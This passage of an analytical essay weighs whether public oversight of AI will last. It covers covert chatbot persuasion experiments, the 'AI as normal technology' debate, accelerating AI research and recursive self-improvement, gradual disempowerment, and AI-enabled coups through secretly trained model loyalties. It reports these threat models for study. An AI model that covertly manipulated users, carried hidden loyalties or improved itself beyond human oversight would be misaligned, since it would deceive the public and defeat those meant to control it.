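But these participants were in a paid study, and most people do not spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters from three states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had a normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

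| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (from −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (from 17 to 25) |

*The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.*

The covert chatbot's effect on views of the $1,500 payment was too small to distinguish from zero, although the shift on the broader scale just passed the researchers' statistical test. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it mentioned. Those who did encounter the argument shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot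 biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The gap between the two methods may narrow with time, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, and it may fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the basic income conversation's effect faded by the same proportion, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.05, not far above the covert campaign's effect, though that might fade too.

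Few people seek out political conversations with chatbots, although estimates depend on the question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of adults have done so. AP-NORC found that 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

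Secret manipulation by a chatbot company therefore looks like a modest danger at present. A small effect could still matter in a close vote. Freitas-Groff found that narrow referendum results can shape policy for a century, so even a one-point effect, if it is real, could occasionally have very lasting consequences. The researchers who tested covert persuasion also only gave the model an instruction, on one low-profile issue, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where independent auditors can look for it. This is a good safeguard as long as somebody is auditing the answers.

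Open persuasion worries me-too campaigns less than it should worry regulators' allies, because either side can buy it.

A group can copy its opponent's methods by renting the same model, and Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists. But supporters of regulation usually have less money for reaching people, and the ability to reach people now seems scarcer than the ability to persuade them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Advertisements, however, reach people who have not chosen to talk to a model.

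AI might also leave people less sure of what they think. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those beliefs had no detectable effect. Some doubt is healthy in citizens, but a campaign for oversight needs people who are sure enough to complain, donate or change their vote.

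### From months to decades

The persuasion studies followed people for ten months at most, and the surveys compare a few recent years. Even in those few years, Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

In Pew's survey, 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. If the younger group stays wary, pressure for oversight could grow for decades as older people die. If their wariness mostly comes from being young and looking for a first job, it will fade as they settle into careers. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would have to survey the same generation again in the 2030s and 2040s.

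Forecasts also provide little evidence about whether oversight will last. The prediction that Congress will pass a strong AI law in early 2027 will be easy to check, but even if it is correct, it will show little about whether anyone enforces the law in 2050. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead.

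Small differences in yearly risk also add up. If oversight has a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has an 86 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. At 2 per cent a year, that falls to 55 per cent. A forecaster asked only about next year would put the chance of survival at 99.5 per cent in one case and 98 per cent in the other, and it would take many decades of results to learn which forecast was better.

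## Whether more capable AI would break the historical pattern

The yearly risk that oversight collapses may not stay the same for thirty years. In every period that the histories and agency data cover, people did nearly all the work of governments, companies and regulators. AI that took over much of this work could create new problems faster than regulators can respond, or weaken the public's control over the state. AI could also let regulators examine far more than they ever have.

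### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will follow the usual pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy and stayed under human control.

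The argument distinguishes between AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Methods can improve in months, but organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a product. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around production lines. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

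Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can require caution where market pressure does not produce it.

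If most harm comes from the use of AI, governments have time to respond with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and licences. In the backlog example, new problems would arrive at the pace of adoption rather than research, so institutions would have a chance of keeping up. Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage from harms it cannot predict in detail. They oppose "nonproliferation", which would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because the knowledge spreads anyway and everyone would then depend on the same few suppliers.

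In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He accepted the argument about jobs but was much more worried about misuse. In their 2026 reply, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the United States is bad at the ordinary policymaking their strategy needs. Resilience requires Congress to legislate and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate, but veto points and procedures have accumulated for decades. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits.

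This concession is serious because the strategy depends on a capacity its own supporters say is missing. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the alternative is worse, because governments that neglect resilience will eventually resort to "extraordinary" measures, which apply before anyone has shown harm, restrict people other than those who would cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would partly fit this description, since it would apply before the harm and might restrict a developer because of what its customers could do, but Congress would have debated and passed it. If a president claimed the same power by emergency decree, the public would have much less control over how he used it.

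If AI is a normal technology governed by a weak policymaking system, regulators would have time to act but would often waste it. That seems closer to the persistence view than to the settlement view.

### Faster progress at two developers

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. The best public evidence on how fast it is growing comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which METR spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate.

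To illustrate regulatory lag, the last column shows how many months of progress at the old pace would fit into 18 months at the new pace. That is about the time between the New York legislature's vote on the RAISE Act and January 2027, when the law takes effect.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before | Old-pace progress in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 34 months |
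| Same index, models from all developers | 1.4 times | 25 months |
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 times | 20 months |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 times | 52 months |

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that estimate means that if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only a fifth without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

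Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of this. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The speed-up may also have a less dramatic explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which relied on large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change, so Anthropic may have had the same one-off jump a year later. If so, progress should now continue at a steady, faster pace. If AI assistance is the cause, each generation of models should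 speed up work on the next, and regulation would keep falling further behind the technology.

OpenAI's figures are even more striking but harder to interpret. They measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training stages. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that, across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. METR found no matching change in trend in two broader capability indices, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026)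 gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument about slow adoption holds however fast AI methods improve, so even a real and lasting acceleration would not refute it. Evidence from software companies supports them so far. Commenting on Anthropic's automation data, Narayanan notes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is unclear.

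AI laboratories are the obvious exception. A developer can use its new model the day it works, without having to sell it or persuade a cautious hospital to adopt it. Regulators may therefore have decades to deal with AI in medicine but only a year or two to deal with AI in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions also look less secure than they did in 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI now matches strong human forecasters. The persuasion prediction still stands mainly because it is limited to acts against people's own interests, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on policy opinions and small charity donations, which people also make willingly.

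In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that the normal technology framework could fail under a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in most work, which he thinks helps them stay in control. A self-improvement loop that runs entirely without people could remove that protection, so he considers it a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) is far more pessimistic, and says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that self-improvement without human oversight must not happen.

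A sceptic, a pessimist and a developer therefore all see danger at the same point, but no public body has the power to stop a company there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and a company that stopped at a loss limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. The limits would also be promises between competitors, who could abandon them without asking the public.

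### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Oversight could also erode slowly, without any sudden jump in AI research. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that votes are only part of the reason why governments serve their citizens. Their argument about the state has five steps:

1. States have needed people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without force. This gave people influence even where they could not vote, and it encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights.
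2. AI could do much of the work instead. Tax revenue would then come mainly from AI profits, and machines could take over many jobs in the police, the army and the civil service.
3. Governments would have strong reasons to accept this. AI would cost less than staff, rival countries would be using it, and an AI system under firm control would not take bribes or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.
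4. Ignoring citizens would then cost a government less. A strike would not stop the economy, and the police could predict and break up protests before they grew.
5. Elections and oversight boards could carry on. But politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what existing laws meant, and few people could follow the reasoning well enough to challenge it.

The central claim can be put as a comparison. A government can afford to ignore its citizens when

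gain from ignoring them > cost in lost votes + cost in lost taxes, work and cooperation

Suppose a government would gain 5 by ignoring people but lose 3 in votes and 6 in cooperation. Ignoring them would leave it worse off, because it would lose 9 in total. If AI cut the loss in cooperation to 1, the total loss would fall to 4, and the government would be better off ignoring them. But if the loss in votes were 6, the total would be 7, and the government would still have to listen.

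So the argument depends on whether votes are enough by themselves. The example of pensioners suggests they might be. Most pensioners no longer work and few could fight in a war, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits because they vote in large numbers. But election results have to be enforced. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, his opponents need officials who disobey him and workers who can shut down the country. Pensioners can rely on such people, but no democracy has yet had to function when nearly everyone was economically unnecessary.

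Other institutions would not necessarily help. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have economic power over its citizens, who would have lost their economic power over the state. The state would also have a reason to regulate the companies leniently, because stopping a dangerous model might cut off money for schools and pensions.

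Very little of this has happened so far. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, which would show whether the second step had begun. Tracking the sources of tax revenue as well would be useful, because a government might still get most of its money from workers long after AI had become a large industry.

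*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a related process, in which governments keep moving their experts to the latest visible crisis until too few people are left who could question AI's recommendations. In the simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These time spans follow from the rates Sahoo assumed, so they are not a forecast. The mechanism is still plausible. It resembles Downs's attention cycle but has a more serious consequence, because each wave of attention takes away experts whom the government does not replace.

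### The oil-state comparison

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with states that rely on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. They do not test the comparison, but political scientists have debated for decades whether oil income weakens democracy.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and region. Ross proposed that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for strong security forces. Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because a country may have been a dictatorship long before it found oil, and a weak economy can make a country look more dependent on oil exports.

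Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, to see whether a country became less democratic as its resource income rose. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found no such pattern, and some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and received the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data to account for this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. The disagreement continues, but the most defensible conclusion is the fairly narrow one that oil income helps existing autocracies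 survive when the government controls it.

That is quite different from what has happened to established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. It saves most of its oil income in a national fund, so taxpayers still pay for most of what the government spends. Venezuela was also an elected democracy with plenty of oil, but its government used high oil prices in the 2000s to strengthen its hold on power. *Lessons from Strange Cases* (Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe, 2008) examined 73 years of data on American states and found that politics was less competitive in those that depended more on natural resources. Those states still held elections and replaced their governors, so the effect was much milder than disempowerment.

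Oil money replaces taxes, but an oil state still needs human soldiers, clerks and police officers. AI might replace them as well, in which case the oil studies would understate the risk to oversight. But most AI income goes to private companies, as oil income did before nationalisation, so a government might become dependent on a few companies instead of independent of everyone. Oversight could erode either way. Public ownership or broad taxation might help if the government depends on a few companies, but might make things worse if AI lets it do without its citizens' taxes and labour.

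### A sudden seizure of power

Disempowerment of this kind would take decades and need no conspiracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a country, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate.

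Coups have often failed because troops did not cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but special forces did not storm the Russian parliament building as planned, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader with enough capable machines would not have to persuade troops. Peterson expects automation to weaken resistance inside bureaucracies too.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and the model might pass this loyalty on to the systems it helped build. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and his colleagues recommend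 that developers and governments prohibit AI from assisting in coups, audit models for hidden loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

There is good reason to doubt that this could happen soon, because a coup still requires physical force, and armies consist mostly of people and buy new equipment slowly. It is also unclear whether anyone could keep a decisive lead. Kapoor and Narayanan say openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, although companies also hold stronger models they have not released.

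Faster progress would make a short lead matter more. If the pace of improvement doubled, a three-month lead would represent as much improvement as a six-month lead did before. If the leader also used AI to speed up its research while rivals could not, its lead would grow longer than three months. But if several developers improved at the same faster pace, no single group would be in charge.

There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. The gradual argument at least suggests warning signs, such as falling tax revenue from workers. A secret loyalty might produce no visible change before someone used it. Inspections, fines and court cases could all look normal until then, so the usual measures of oversight would give little warning.

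### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some evidence on AI and political control already exists, but it comes from China, which was not a democracy to begin with. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied how local governments there used facial recognition in the 2010s. They combined records of nearly three million government contracts with news-based data on about 9,000 episodes of unrest.

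The researchers first found that local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. Comparing places with more and fewer cameras would not show whether the technology worked, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. The researchers instead used weather that makes protests more likely, since its timing is unrelated to police budgets. The same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology, which suggests that the technology, or something that came with it, was suppressing protest.

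The companies that won these contracts later developed more software, including products for private customers. The contracts gave the government a tool of control and gave its AI industry money and data, so repression did not slow innovation. In later work on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

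Surveillance had not made protest impossible, however. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. Police reportedly used phone data to track down participants afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. It may have given way partly because it still needed people to go to work and comply with its rules. This study supports one step in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, that AI can make protest less effective, but it cannot show that AI would turn a democracy into an autocracy.

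### AI on the overseers' side

Regulators and campaigners can use AI too. An agency could sort company filings with a language model like the one Tran and colleagues used on public comments.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 filings a year, of which 100 hide a serious violation. If software flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, staff have 585 filings to read instead of 10,000. The agency would miss ten violations, which is far better than most agencies do now. This would ease the shortage of expert staff that Dickinson describes.

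AI can also check computer code. Narayanan and Kapoor mention formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. An inspector could ask a company for such a proof and check it with a separate program, without having to trust the company. But someone still has to specify what the program should do, and nobody has a mathematical specification for some goals, such as fair hiring.

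AI may also make participation easier. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with several thousand people in Britain. The mediator read each group member's opinion on a political question, drafted a statement the group might share, and revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Such a tool could let many more people help write AI rules, but the company that supplied it would need oversight, because a slightly biased mediator could steer thousands of discussions.

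All these benefits depend on overseers having systems about as good as those they oversee. In the filing example, a company with better software could rewrite its documents until the agency's software no longer flagged them. If the detection rate fell from 90 per cent to 30 per cent, staff would still be busy reading about 525 filings, but 70 violations would go unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the models themselves are also becoming harder to monitor.

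Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about equal access because of what happened in cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they could examine their own systems from the inside. This is good evidence that powerful tools need not help attackers more than defenders. But a regulator, unlike those defenders, sees only what the company shows it, so even with a better model it cannot find a safety test that the developer never handed over.

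Regulators would therefore need good AI, a legal right to use it on companies' internal records, and a choice of suppliers. An agency that rented its only analysis system from the company it was investigating could lose access during a dispute, and could not be sure that the system analyzed that company's documents impartially.

### Where persistence and erosion part

The disagreement between the persistence view and the erosion view comes down to four premises, and they are not equally uncertain.

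| Premise | Persistence if | Erosion if | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New problems arrive only as fast as organisations adopt AI | AI research accelerates itself beyond institutions' ability to respond | Progress has sped up at Anthropic, but the cause is disputed |
| Dependence on citizens | States still need people, or votes are enough without that need | Governments can do without people's work and ignore their votes | Workers still supply most tax revenue |
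| Concentration | Several rivals have similar systems | One small group gets a long lead | Competitors are close, but the strongest models are unreleased |
| Access to tools | Overseers have comparable AI and can inspect internal records | Overseers have weaker AI and see what companies choose to show | Deep access exists at a few companies, by invitation |

Faster AI progress alone would lengthen regulatory lag without ending oversight. It becomes much more dangerous if control of AI is also concentrated, because a leading group could get too far ahead for anyone to restrain, and by the time regulators responded, the group might no longer have to obey them.

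Dependence on citizens probably changes most slowly, since ending it would mean replacing workers, officials and soldiers across a whole country. It is also the hardest to restore, because a legislature can give inspectors new powers in a single session but cannot easily make people economically necessary again. Access to tools is the premise governments can affect soonest, by granting inspection rights and funding public computing.

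The slow and fast dangers also need different defences. A country that still gets most of its revenue from taxing wages in 2040 would have little reason to fear gradual disempowerment yet, but its tax base would not protect it from a secret loyalty in the software that runs its army.
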